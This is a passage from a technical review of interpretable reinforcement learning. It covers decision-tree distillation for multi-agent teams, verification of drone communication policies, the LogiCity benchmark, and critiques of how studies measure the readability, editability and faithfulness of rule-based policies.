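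The function for "close by" applies the same sigmoid to the distance itself. It returns 0.5 when the objects touch and rises toward 1 as they move apart, so it is nearly constant beyond a few pixels. The hand-written Seaquest test that helped motivate GRAIL had the same defect. The code used in the experiments may differ from the printed version, and training can partly compensate for a bad predicate by adjusting the rule weights and the network. Shindo and colleagues don't report how much of GPT-4o's output they checked or corrected.

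## Environments with different agents, inputs and tasks

Most of the agents discussed so far act alone, and researchers usually tested them on the task they had learned. In other environments, agents with different roles may have to work together, or one agent may have to combine facts about objects with exact measurements. The environment may also change after training, or the tasks may be too open-ended to list in advance.

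### Why accurate copies can make a bad team

Suppose five networks control a team, and each is copied into its own decision tree. If each tree matches its network in 95% of steps and the errors are independent, all five match in $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ of steps. For all five to match in 95% of steps, each tree would need to match its network in about 99%.

Some teams fail for a different reason: the members' choices have to fit together. Imagine two defenders who must cover two targets, one real and one a decoy. The networks send whichever defender is closer to the real target and the other to the decoy, and each defender is closer in half of the episodes. Now suppose the trees are too small to compare distances, so each can only learn one fixed destination:

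| Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Fidelity of each tree | Episodes with both targets covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the real target | always the real target | 50% | 0% |
| always the real target | always the decoy | 50% | 100% |

Fitting each tree separately gives no basis for preferring the second pair. Testing one tree alongside the other defender's network doesn't help either, because any fixed destination then covers both targets in half of the episodes.

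IVIPER, one of two algorithms introduced in *MAVIPER*, has this weakness. It runs VIPER, the single-agent extraction method, once for each agent while the trained networks control all the others. This works if only one agent will use a tree, or if the agents don't need to coordinate.

The other algorithm, also called MAVIPER, fits the trees together:

1. Run the current trees as a team, and record the states they reach and the actions the networks would take there.
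2. For each agent, draw more examples from states where its worst action would cost a lot, averaged over what the other agents might do.
3. Before adding a level to one agent's tree, predict whether each agent's finished tree would match its network in each example.
4. Discard the examples in which too few agents would match, and choose the next splits using the rest.
5. Move to the next agent, and continue until every tree has reached its maximum depth.

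Step 4 discards these examples because one agent's correct action may achieve little if its teammates are wrong.

The researchers tested both algorithms in three simulated worlds. When one agent used a tree six levels deep and the others kept their networks, the team retained at least 75% of its performance in nearly every case. The algorithms differed more when whole teams switched to trees. In one world, two defenders protect two targets from an adversary that doesn't know which is real. Defenders using trees four levels deep succeeded against a range of adversaries in 33% of episodes with IVIPER and 77% with MAVIPER.

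The features the trees test help explain the gap. Each MAVIPER defender mostly tested its position relative to one target, and the two defenders usually focused on different targets. Both IVIPER defenders focused on the real target, much like the first pair in the table. Their shared focus also makes it easier for the adversary to work out which target is real. Joint fitting helped less in a world where two predators chase two prey, where MAVIPER's teams were significantly better than IVIPER's in only two of the combinations of team and tree depth.

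### Coordinating through shared examples

Growing the trees together is slow. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, introduced HYDRAVIPER, which fits each tree separately but gives all teammates the same weighted examples. The weight of a state is

$$w(s) = \bar{Q}(s, \mathbf{a}^*) - \min_{\mathbf{a}} \bar{Q}(s, \mathbf{a})$$

Here $\bar{Q}$ is the average of the teammates' action values, $\mathbf{a}^*$ is the combination of actions their networks choose, and the minimum is over every combination the team could choose. The trees therefore all concentrate on states where a bad combination would be much worse for the team than the chosen one.

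This weighting would not solve the example with two fixed destinations, because every episode there matters equally. But HYDRAVIPER also tests the trees from each round as a team and keeps the best team, so it would pick the second pair if any round produced it. To save time, it runs more of these tests on the teams that look most promising.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on two of the simulated worlds and on traffic lights modelled on real roads in Cologne and Ingolstadt. All the trees were at most four levels deep:

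| Task and measure | Networks | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 |
| Defenders, reward (higher is better) | 8.19 | 6.94 | 7.74 | 7.72 |
| Cologne, queue length (lower is better) | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| Ingolstadt, queue length (lower is better) | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 |

HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER on the first two tasks and took much less time. On navigation, it finished in about three and a half minutes, while MAVIPER took nearly six hours. It also produced shorter queues than the neural networks in both cities, though only the Ingolstadt difference is clearly larger than the uncertainty in the averages.

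MAVIPER produced longer queues than IVIPER in both cities, even though it was designed for coordination. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so it may not be worse, but joint fitting showed no benefit there.

HYDRAVIPER has trouble with large teams because it must consider every combination of actions. Ten agents with five actions each have almost 10 million combinations. The seven intersections in Ingolstadt have 1,944. When Chen and colleagues used the road map to divide them into two teams, the larger team had 72 combinations, and the running time fell by 20% with no loss in performance. This should work when distant agents barely affect each other, which is plausible for traffic lights. It seems less suitable for a team in which a scout's report changes what everyone else should do.

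### Drones that send each other messages

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled the policies of communicating agents into decision trees. Teams of three to seven identical drones search a 20-by-20 grid for three targets. A drone detects targets up to two cells away and can send one of 128 message codes to drones within eight cells.

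For teams of five, trees 15 levels deep matched the networks in 97.9% of decisions. The features again made a large difference. With the drones' raw observations alone, trees of the same depth reached 78.2%. Adding distances and other spatial features raised this to 89.4%, adding features of the messages raised it to 94.7%, and adding features such as the time remaining raised it to 97.9%.

Each of these trees has about 1,800 internal nodes, so a team of five has about 9,000 tests. Trees 20 levels deep have about 4,200 nodes each and are only slightly more faithful, at 98.3%. Nobody can read a policy this large in full. Farooq and Iqbal intend the full trees for automatic verification and suggest that auditors read only small parts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. Even then, auditors can understand a test for a particular message code only if somebody has worked out what the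 drones use that code for.

They verified the trees by translating them into models for PRISM, which calculates the probability of events in systems with random behavior. A model of the whole team would be too large, so they checked collisions between two drones at a time and represented the other drones by statistics from 1,000 recorded runs. Adding up the collision probabilities for every pair gives an upper limit on the probability of any collision in the team.

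The five-drone team met 16 of 18 requirements. Its collision probability was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. Its probability of finding all three targets within 200 steps was 43.8%, short of the required 50%. It also scored 68.8% on role specialization, short of the required 75%. This requirement tested whether one drone was more than twice as far from a target as another. Farooq and Iqbal attribute the specialization failure to the lack of any feature for roles, such as which target a drone should pursue. Because the drones are identical, the experiment provides little evidence about verifying teams whose members have different abilities.

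### How much the verification guarantees

These results apply to the trees, but a network that disagrees with its tree in 2.1% of decisions could behave differently. Farooq and Iqbal calculate a worst-case limit on how much higher the network's collision probability could be by multiplying the number of steps by the disagreement rate. The result is $200 \times 0.021 = 4.2$, which is useless as a limit because no probability can exceed 1.

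They therefore ran the networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. That is reassuring, but it comes from simulation, and they could have done the same test without any trees. The verification would be more useful if the trees controlled the drones.

Even for the trees, the calculation depends on how well the recorded statistics represent the other drones. Seven drones form 21 pairs, whose collision probabilities add up to 0.41%. Farooq and Iqbal allow for an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points in total. This raises the upper bound to about 2.1%, above the permitted 1%, although the paper claims that it stays well below. The collision rate in simulation was 0.38%, so the team probably meets the requirement, but this calculation doesn't prove it.

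### Learning the traffic rules of a simulated city

A city contains more kinds of agent than the drones' grid, and different rules apply to them. *LogiCity* (2024), a benchmark by Li, Li and colleagues, simulates a city with pedestrians, ambulances, police cars and reckless drivers. First-order rules determine how they should behave. For example, one rule makes an agent stop if an ambulance is close:

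$$\text{Stop}(X) \leftarrow \text{IsClose}(X, Y),\ \text{IsAmbulance}(Y)$$

In the main task, the learner controls one agent along a route of more than 40 steps and chooses between slow, normal, fast and stop. It doesn't know the rules, but it receives the correct truth value of every predicate for the agents in view. An attempt succeeds if the agent breaks no rules and arrives in at most twice the number of steps that a rule-following agent needs. These are the success rates for some of the methods:

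| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows the rules | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MaxSynth, which searches for rules | 100% | 25% | 15% |
| HRI, which learns rules with a network's help | 37% | 48% | 8% |
| Ordinary network trained on correct decisions | 61% | 20% | 12% |
| Neural logic machine trained on reward | 53% | 47% | 29% |
| DQN trained on reward | 35% | 42% | 9% |

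MaxSynth and HRI also learned from the decisions of the agent that knows the rules. Popper, another program that searches for rules, solved the easy level but ran out of time on the others.

The learners fail to find a correct set of rules even though the available predicates can express one and the detectors make no mistakes, so missing predicates can't explain this result. The harder levels have more predicates and more complex rules, and the number of possible rules grows very quickly with both.

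The best method on the hard level, a neural logic machine, doesn't give people rules to read either. It is a network whose layers imitate the application of logical rules, but what it learns stays in its weights. On a fourth level, where rules govern all four actions, it succeeded in 15% of attempts, compared with 5% for random choices. Li and colleagues built this agent themselves because most existing methods that combine logic with reinforcement learning were too closely tailored to simpler environments.

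These scores are from 2024. Scopus, a database of academic papers, lists 13 citations of the benchmark, so newer methods may have done better.

### When the agent sees pictures instead of predicates

In a second task in *LogiCity*, the models receive a picture of the city, along with each agent's position, size, direction and priority. They predict the truth values of the predicates, then use those values to predict every agent's next action. The researchers trained the models either with correct labels for both the predicates and the actions, which ties each predicate to its intended meaning, or with labels for the actions alone.

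On the hard level, the models trained on both kinds of label predicted 41% to 49% of actions correctly, while those trained only on action labels reached 65% to 72%. The researchers explain that errors in reading the picture do more damage when the two parts learn separately. A model trained only on actions can compensate for such errors by changing what its predicates represent. That probably improves its score, but it also allows reasoning shortcuts, in which a predicate called "ambulance" comes to mean something else.

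### Why relations and exact control need different vocabularies

The drones and simulated cars choose from a few actions. A real car also has to control how hard it brakes, and a relation such as "close" leaves out the numbers needed for that.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and has to stop for a pedestrian. Stopping from a speed $v$ within a distance $d$ requires a deceleration of $v^2/2d$, which is 2.5 metres per second squared if the pedestrian is 20 metres away and 5 if the pedestrian is 10 metres away. The rule "if a pedestrian is close, brake" gives the same deceleration in both cases. If that deceleration is 2.5, the car hits the nearer pedestrian, and if it is 5, the car stops 10 metres too early for the farther one.

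Dividing speed and distance into ten intervals each would improve this, but it could take up to 100 rules for one pedestrian. Those numerical rules would also be a poor way to express that everyone should give way to an ambulance, because that depends on the type of vehicle as well as its position.

Here, a rule can combine both vocabularies by testing a relation and then applying a formula, as in "if a pedestrian is ahead, brake at $v^2/2d$". A person can still read and check this rule, but someone has to know the formula, and no formula this simple can control a running robot with many joints. The usual compromise, as in NEXUS for Atari games, is to let rules choose the goal and neural networks control the movements, but this leaves the movements unexplained.

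### When an easier game defeats the agent

An agent can also fail because its environment changes after training, even if the change makes the task easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that trained agents fail on simplified versions of Atari games. The altered games include Boxing with a red player and Bowling with the player's position shifted.

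A coincidence in the original game can cause this kind of failure. Suppose an agent has to rescue divers, and during training a shark always swims next to the diver. "The diver is to the right" and "the shark is to the right" are true in the same states, so a network earns the same reward whichever one it uses. If it uses the shark, removing the sharks makes the game safer, but the agent can no longer locate the divers.

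Extracting rules doesn't fix this, because a rule about the shark and a rule about the diver both match the network perfectly in the original game. The data gives a rule learner no basis for choosing the correct one. Running DAgger in the altered game wouldn't help, because it would label the new states with the network's actions, which are wrong there. The advantage of rules is that a person may notice that "go right if the shark is to the right" is a strange way to rescue divers, and correct it before anyone changes the game.

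People had written and corrected NEXUS's rules, including the one for rescuing divers, so the agent didn't have to discover what mattered. Its high score in Seaquest without enemies therefore doesn't show that symbolic agents cope better with simplified games.

The wall-following tree in DistShift and the coordinate trees in DoorKey show that rules an agent learns on its own can fail just as networks do. Success seems to depend on whether the policy uses the right conditions, and writing them as rules mainly makes this easier to check.

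### Do programs generalize better than networks?

Researchers have often claimed that programs generalize better to new situations than networks do. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) re-tests this claim. The comparison can easily be unfair if the program uses hand-written relations and the network gets only raw coordinates, because in the DoorKey tests the vocabulary used to describe the environment mattered more than whether the policy was a program or a network.

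*LogiCity* offers a fairer comparison because every method in its main task receives the same predicates. The city contains different combinations of agents during training and testing. For instance, a learner might train on an ambulance with a pedestrian and a police car with a pedestrian, then be tested on an ambulance with a police car. Performance dropped considerably for the models tested this way, but less for those with a logical structure.

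The neural logic machine also adapted to new rules faster than an ordinary network. After learning the easy level, it needed only 30% of the medium level's training data to reach its best result.

These results support using logical structure, but first-order rules govern the whole city, which favors learners that assume such rules exist. Real traffic may be less orderly. The neural logic machine is also a network that people cannot read, so its success doesn't show that a readable program would generalize equally well.

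A better test of programs would use tasks where a loop or a counter matters, such as checking balanced parentheses at depths beyond the training examples. Moving a key to a different column is a weaker test, because a policy needs only the right relation to handle it.

### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

Language-model agents face the most varied tasks. A user may ask the same agent to book a train and then repair a program. The extraction methods for games assume a fixed set of features and actions, which such an agent doesn't have.

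A language model agent's state includes all the text it has read so far. A predicate such as "the user has approved the payment" has no simple test, so evaluating it may require another language model, which can make mistakes. The agent's actions can also be text, so measuring fidelity requires deciding whether "book the 9:15 train" and "reserve a seat on the 9:15" count as the same action. Even a rule list that matches the agent on every recorded task may lack the predicates needed for a new task.

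A language model can write rules much more easily than a person can extract them from its behavior. In *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Claude wrote driving rules for traffic lights, bad weather, cyclists and other situations. The researchers matched the rules to conditions and actions in CARLA, a driving simulator, and dropped those that CARLA could not support or observe, such as rules about using the horn. About 100 rules remained. The Safety Agent, which applied them, had priority over every other part of the system.

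Claude wrote these rules as a policy, and they may not describe how Claude itself would drive. Similarly, the game-playing programs that language models write may not describe how the models themselves would play. One test would be to show Claude many traffic scenes, record the action it chooses in each, and measure how often its written rules give the same action. Low fidelity would mean that the rules explain the model poorly, even if they are good rules for driving.

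A small experiment in *LogiCity* comes closer to extracting rules from a model's decisions. The researchers described traffic scenes in words, gave several language models five worked examples each, and asked them 117 multiple-choice questions about what an agent would do next. GPT-4o answered 59.0% correctly. People, who had read more examples, scored 81.2%, and random guessing scored 25.3%.

GPT-4o tended to rely on common sense, for example by assuming that reckless cars always drive fast, instead of inferring the city's actual rules from the examples. This habit can be written as a readable rule, "If the car is reckless, answer fast", which explains some of GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4 had a strong bias toward "slow" and recognized only 2.2% of the cases where the agent should stop. But researchers found these habits by examining the answers to a narrow quiz, and newer models may not share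 them.

Li and colleagues suggest combining a language model with a formal rule learner, so that one proposes rules and the other checks them. This could also work for extraction if the checker compared each proposed rule with an agent's recorded decisions. The language model could supply new predicates as new tasks appeared, which would ease the vocabulary problem. Somebody would still have to test whether the predicates it labels as true are in fact true. The recorded decisions would also cover only the tasks the agent had attempted.

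## Testing the claimed gains in interpretability

Researchers usually describe rule-based and hybrid agents as interpretable, which can mean at least four things: that people can predict what the agent will do, find its faults, edit its behavior, or prove something about it. An agent can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, the trees for the five-drone team contain about 9,000 tests in total, so a computer can check them, but nobody could predict what the drones would do by reading them.

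Each claim needs its own test:

| Claim | A direct test | What researchers tend to report |
|---|---|---|
| People can predict the agent | Show people new states and ask for the next action, then compare them with people who have only watched the agent play | The number of rules |
| People can find its faults | Plant a known fault and count how many people find it with and without the rules | A fault that the researchers found themselves |
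| People can edit it | Ask outsiders to make a specific change, then check that it works and that nothing else broke | An edit by the researchers |
| People can prove things about it | State a property in advance and prove it for the whole system that will run | A proof about the rules alone |

### Counting rules and checks

Simulatability, meaning how easily a person can work out by hand what a policy will do in a given state, is the closest of these ideas to everyday "understanding". Testing it properly takes volunteers, so researchers often count things instead. In October 2026, Emunds and colleagues used three such proxies to compare NEXUS, whose rules only choose among neural skills, with NUDGE, whose weighted rules choose every movement. They counted the rules, the conditions in all the rules together, and the average number of checks per decision:

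$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} C_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible outcomes, and $C_k$ is the number of conditions a person has to check to reach outcome $k$.

For this count, the 16 rules in NUDGE's Seaquest policy are read as a list from top to bottom. The first rule, "go up if oxygen is low", takes one check. The third has four conditions and follows two rules with one condition each, so it takes six checks. The last rule takes all 46. The 16 totals add up to 377, an average of 23.56 checks per rule. The fixed rules in NEXUS have four outcomes, which take one, three, four and four checks.

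| Agent | Rules | Conditions | Average checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, fixed rules choose the skill | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, rules narrow the skills and a network chooses | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

Emunds and colleagues conclude that NEXUS makes the policy almost an order of magnitude simpler and that its rules fit easily into a person's working memory.

### Why the counts flatter NEXUS

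The main problem is that the counts leave out the neural skills. Suppose a shark is close and the submarine has plenty of oxygen and room for more divers. After three checks, a person knows that NEXUS will use its fighting skill, but not whether the submarine will turn, dive or fire. The skill's neural network chooses from 18 actions. Each skill network has three layers of 64 units, with more than 8,000 weights between those layers alone.

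NUDGE's longer list covers these movements. One of its rules makes the submarine fire left if it is facing left and a visible enemy is to its left at the same depth. Most of the 46 conditions are used for choices like this, so the table compares rules for every movement with rules for choosing a goal.

Emunds and colleagues acknowledge that the counts cover only the symbolic layer, and they leave a user study for future work. But the counts are misleading even as a comparison between versions of NEXUS. The version with the best scores uses a network to make the final choice of skill, and it is harder to predict than the version with fixed rules. An agent with no rules at all would score even better, with zero on all three measures.

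The arithmetic also treats the two agents differently. For NEXUS, checking stops as soon as the answer is clear, so low oxygen triggers surfacing after one check even though that rule has two conditions. For NUDGE, every condition of every failed rule counts. A person would stop at the first false condition, because if no enemy is at the submarine's depth, it doesn't matter which way the submarine is facing. If every failed rule failed at its first condition, NUDGE's average would be

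$$\frac{(0 + 1 + \dots + 15) + 46}{16} \approx 10.4$$

which is about 3.5 times the figure for NEXUS instead of eight times.

A different correction makes NUDGE look worse. The agent weighs all its rules together instead of treating them as an ordered list. To predict its action exactly, a person would have to check all 46 conditions, some once for each shark, and then combine the results using the rules' weights. So the figure of 23.56 doesn't describe how a person or the agent would reach a decision.

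Weighting the outcomes equally is another simplification. In the version of NEXUS where a network makes the final choice, the agent surfaced in about 7% of steps, collected divers in about 20%, and fought in the rest. An average over the states the agent visits would be easy to compute and more useful.

The neural skills in NEXUS may well still be worth having, since NUDGE scored only 47 points in Seaquest in these experiments, far below NEXUS. But people should compare the two agents' readability at the same level, either the choice of goal or the choice of action.

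### Proxies for 40,000 distilled policies

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tried to find proxies that treat different kinds of policy alike. They copied trained networks into 15 kinds of student: linear formulas, ordinary trees in five sizes, trees with slanted splits in five sizes, and very small networks in four sizes. They did this for 16 environments, including simple control tasks, simulated robots and four Atari games. This produced about 40,000 students, but only about 400 played Atari.

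They measured simulatability in two senses. They used the time the policy takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of working out a single decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. The two measures can differ a lot for a tree, because each decision follows only one path through it.

Software libraries process many numbers at once, so a large network and a small one can take almost the same time to run. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" each policy into plain Python that does one operation after another. Before unfolding, policies of the same kind got nearly the same scores even when their sizes differed greatly.

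For example, they print a linear policy for MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With the position $x$ and velocity $v$, it computes a score for each action:

- push left: $0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575$
- don't push: $-0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63$
- push right: $-0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054$

If $x$ is −0.5 and $v$ is 0.02, the scores are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right.

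Trees were more interpretable than small networks when measured by time, but a network could score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. No form of policy was best in every environment. A small network gave the best trade-off between return and simplicity on LunarLander, while a tree did on Pong. Simpler policies didn't always earn lower returns. On LunarLander, students could become somewhat simpler without losing any return, and on Pong only the simpler students solved the game.

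None of the students scored the 2,000 points that Kohler and colleagues required to count Seaquest as solved. A readable program might still solve the game, since the researchers made few attempts at Atari games and their trees had at most a few hundred leaves. They also trained a model to predict the two measures from features of the environment, and the number of state variables was the most important feature for both. This supports the view that larger environments need more complex policies, but part of the relationship is automatic, because a linear policy needs one multiplication per variable and action whether or not the variable matters.

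Kohler and colleagues regard their proxies as validated partly because they agree with earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than equations. This agreement shows only that the proxies put some kinds of model in the expected order, because nobody tried to follow these 40,000 policies by hand. Running time also probably understates how hard formulas are to follow compared with trees, because a processor multiplies 30.830 by 0.02 about as easily as it checks whether 0.02 is above zero, while a person finds the multiplication harder.

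### What people could do with the rules

Studies with people are rare and small. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) gave 15 people three policies for CartPole: a decision tree, a decision list and a network. The participants worked out each policy's action in five states by hand, then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was.

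Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with both. The result is more convincing because the researchers had simplified the network's weights to make it easier to calculate. When the participants saw the full network afterward, they consistently said they would have given up on it.

However, Silva and colleagues report ratings and times but not how many of the predictions were correct, so people could have been faster with the tree and still have made mistakes. CartPole also has only four state variables, and the hardened tree worked well there, scoring 499.5, almost the same as the soft tree it came from. On LunarLander, hardening reduced the score from 97.9 to −88, so even if people found that tree easy to follow, its policy would still crash.

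In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) ran a larger study on a harder game. They copied networks that play MsPacman into trees, and 50 participants used one of these trees to work out which action it would take in selected states. The researchers recorded accuracy and response time, and after four trials they asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust.

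The study's design can't show that the tree made the agent easier to understand. Every participant saw the same tree, and there was no group with another model or with no model, so there is nothing to compare the results with. The tree's vocabulary is a bigger problem. Its tests use 16 features computed by a neural network, and the features have numbers instead of names. In one example that Qian and colleagues give, a person would reason as follows:

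1. Feature 13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, so go right.
2. Feature 7 is 0, which is at most 1.97, so go left.
3. Feature 11 is 11.71, which is at most 20.08, so go left again and choose action 7.

Anyone who can compare two numbers can follow the tree correctly without knowing whether a ghost is nearby. High accuracy would show that people can do this, but not that they understand the agent's behavior. A high trust rating would also be hard to interpret unless people gave low ratings to trees that play badly. Qian and colleagues leave naming the features and comparing several models with users to future work.

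In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), people repeatedly teamed up with interpretable agents in Overcooked-AI, a cooperative cooking game. This is closer to how people would use a readable policy, because a teammate has to anticipate the agent's actions over many steps. The researchers caution that the game is fairly simple and short, and they expect good agents to need larger decision trees in more complex environments. They also suggest that language may be an easier way to communicate a policy than a tree.

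A better test of prediction would show participants the screen and ask what the agent will do next. The rules only receive what the object detector reports, so if the detector misses a shark that a person can see, that person will predict the wrong action even when applying the rules perfectly. Giving participants a clean list of objects and their positions removes this source of error and makes the agent look easier to predict than it is.

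### The Pong player that watched its opponent

The most convincing example of finding a fault comes from Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. In 2024, Delfosse and colleagues built agents called SCoBots, which choose actions from named concepts such as the distance between a paddle and the ball. They could see from these concepts that one agent was following its opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

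This works in the ordinary game because the opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height predicts the ball's height well. An agent that relies on the paddle can win, and its score doesn't reveal the problem. But if the opponent stopped moving, the agent could no longer use the paddle to locate the ball. Delfosse and colleagues corrected the agent by removing the opponent's paddle from the concepts it could use, so it had to rely on the ball.

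This is a good result because the fault was real, the score had hidden it, and knowing the cause suggested a simple repair. The result depends on each concept representing only what it is named for. With concept leakage, the agent could have received information about the opponent through another concept's values, and removing the paddle wouldn't have helped.

It's less clear that an outsider would have found the fault by reading the policy. Emunds and colleagues print a Pong decision tree from a SCoBots agent that still uses the opponent's position. Five of its 31 tests involve the opponent, and one of those five leads to the same action either way. Many more involve the ball. Several tests compare a horizontal position with a vertical one, for example by subtracting the opponent's vertical position from the ball's horizontal position, and the result has no obvious meaning. A reader who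 already suspected the opponent's paddle could quickly find the tests that use it, but others might reasonably conclude that the agent tracks the ball.

There was also no comparison group, because nobody measured how long the fault would have taken to find by testing an ordinary network. The people who found it had designed the method. Moving the opponent's paddle while leaving the ball alone would reveal the fault immediately, but somebody would have to think of that test. The wall-following tree in DistShift and the faulty clause that Claude found in KeyDoor also support the view that explicit conditions help people work out what to test.

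A policy built on readable concepts can still have faults. SCoBots agents scored 1,055 in Seaquest and 2,777 in Kangaroo, but zero in both when researchers removed the enemies. Someone still has to read the policy, recognize the problem and correct it for each game.

### Editing the rules

Baugh and colleagues offer some of the clearest evidence that editing the rules can work. Their rewritten rules for the door task worked without retraining in two modified versions of the task. In one, the agent has to use its "toggle" action in front of the goal, and in the other, it has to stand on the goal first. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed at both.

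The comparison isn't entirely fair to the network, because the researchers used their knowledge of the new tasks to edit the rules but gave the network no new information. A fairer test would compare how long a person takes to edit the rules with how long it takes to retrain the network on each new task.

The editors were also the people who had designed the system. Each edited program has only four rules, but the rules use predicates that the agent invented during training. One rule is roughly "toggle if a1 and a12 are true and a3 is false". To change it, an editor must first work out what a1, a3 and a12 mean from the squares the agent can see. The researchers did this, but an outsider might find it much harder than changing "is bigger" to "same color", the edit Delfosse and colleagues made in their fish game.

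Testing edits only on small programs can also make editing look safer than it would be in larger ones. A person can check every case where a changed rule applies when there are four rules, but in a decision list with 300 clauses, a new clause near the top can take over states that many later clauses used to handle. A proper test would therefore also measure whether the agent can still do tasks the edit wasn't meant to affect.

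### Whether rules are easier to prove things about

The usual way to prove a property is to have a solver search for a counterexample. For LunarLander, Kohler and colleagues give the example of checking whether there is any state close to the ground in which the policy pushes the lander downward. If the solver proves that there is none, the property holds for the policy. If it finds one, the lander may be at risk of crashing.

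They generated 500 random questions of this kind for each environment and measured how long the solver took to answer those with no counterexample. Verification time rose roughly exponentially as the policies became slower or larger, as measured by the two proxies. This is a good reason to prefer small policies, but we can learn little from it about rules, because every policy tested was a small network. Trees need a different solver, and Kohler and colleagues decided that comparing times between solvers would not be meaningful. They criticize Bastani and colleagues, who introduced VIPER, for making such a comparison.

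Random questions also leave out much of the difficulty, which is choosing properties that people care about proving. Solving each question in a second is of little use if the important ones are missing, and Kohler and colleagues acknowledge that designing questions to cover every risk is an open problem.

For a hybrid agent, the proof also has to include the networks. NEXUS's fixed rules guarantee that it selects the surfacing skill when oxygen is low. A user would actually want a guarantee that the submarine then reaches the surface, but this is much harder to prove because it also requires verifying the surfacing network and the way the game responds to its actions.

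### Whether a readable copy explains the network

Many of these claims concern a student policy copied from a trained network, and critics can object that reading the student explains only the student's actions. A person who follows a decision tree to the leaf "push right" learns why the tree pushes right. The network may have computed the same action differently, or it may have chosen another action. Saulières describes the readable policy as the main result of such methods, with explanations of single actions derived from it, so when the policy is a copy, those explanations apply to the copy's actions.

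Qian and colleagues report results that make the objection concrete. They copied a DQN agent for LunarLander into a tree and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get a probability for each action:

| Student | Agreement with the network | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

If both agreement figures come from the same states, the two students choose different actions in between 5% and 49% of them, even though each is supposed to explain the same network. The logistic regression also earns about twice the network's return, so its formulas don't capture whatever makes the network play badly.

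Even perfect agreement can be uninformative. In MsPacman, another of their networks took the same action throughout, so every student matched it. A tree could match such a network whatever features it tested, even if it tested none.

The best reply is that the student can replace the network, and the student's conditions then become the actual reasons for the agent's behavior. This would work well for the six-clause lists in KeyDoor. Qian and colleagues' trees matched the return of two of their MsPacman networks almost exactly.

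But a good return isn't enough. The MsPacman trees still need a network to turn the screen into 16 unnamed features, so deploying a tree means deploying that network too. The reply works better for the LunarLander students, which use quantities such as speed and angle that people can understand and sensors can measure. It doesn't work for an agent like NEXUS unless somebody also replaces the neural skills.

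Replacing a network with a tree also doesn't explain the network's past actions. If a network was driving when a car crashed, investigators need to know why that network acted as it did. A tree that would have braked may be a good replacement, but it doesn't explain why the network failed to brake.

The reply is weakest in complex environments, because the student often can't perform the task well enough to replace the network. None of Kohler and colleagues' students solved Seaquest, and the tree in the table earned less than half of its teacher's return. In such cases, people who want the network's performance have to keep the network, and the student is again just an approximate description of it.

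A student can still be useful as a source of guesses to test on the network. If a tree copied from a Pong network uses the opponent's paddle, a researcher can move only that paddle in the network's input and see whether the action changes. If it does, that is direct evidence that the network uses the paddle too, even if the tree is unfaithful elsewhere. Tappler and colleagues did something similar when they enforced mined rules on trained agents and checked whether the reward rose. Such tests take more work than reading the tree, and they can only confirm or reject guesses that the tree suggests.
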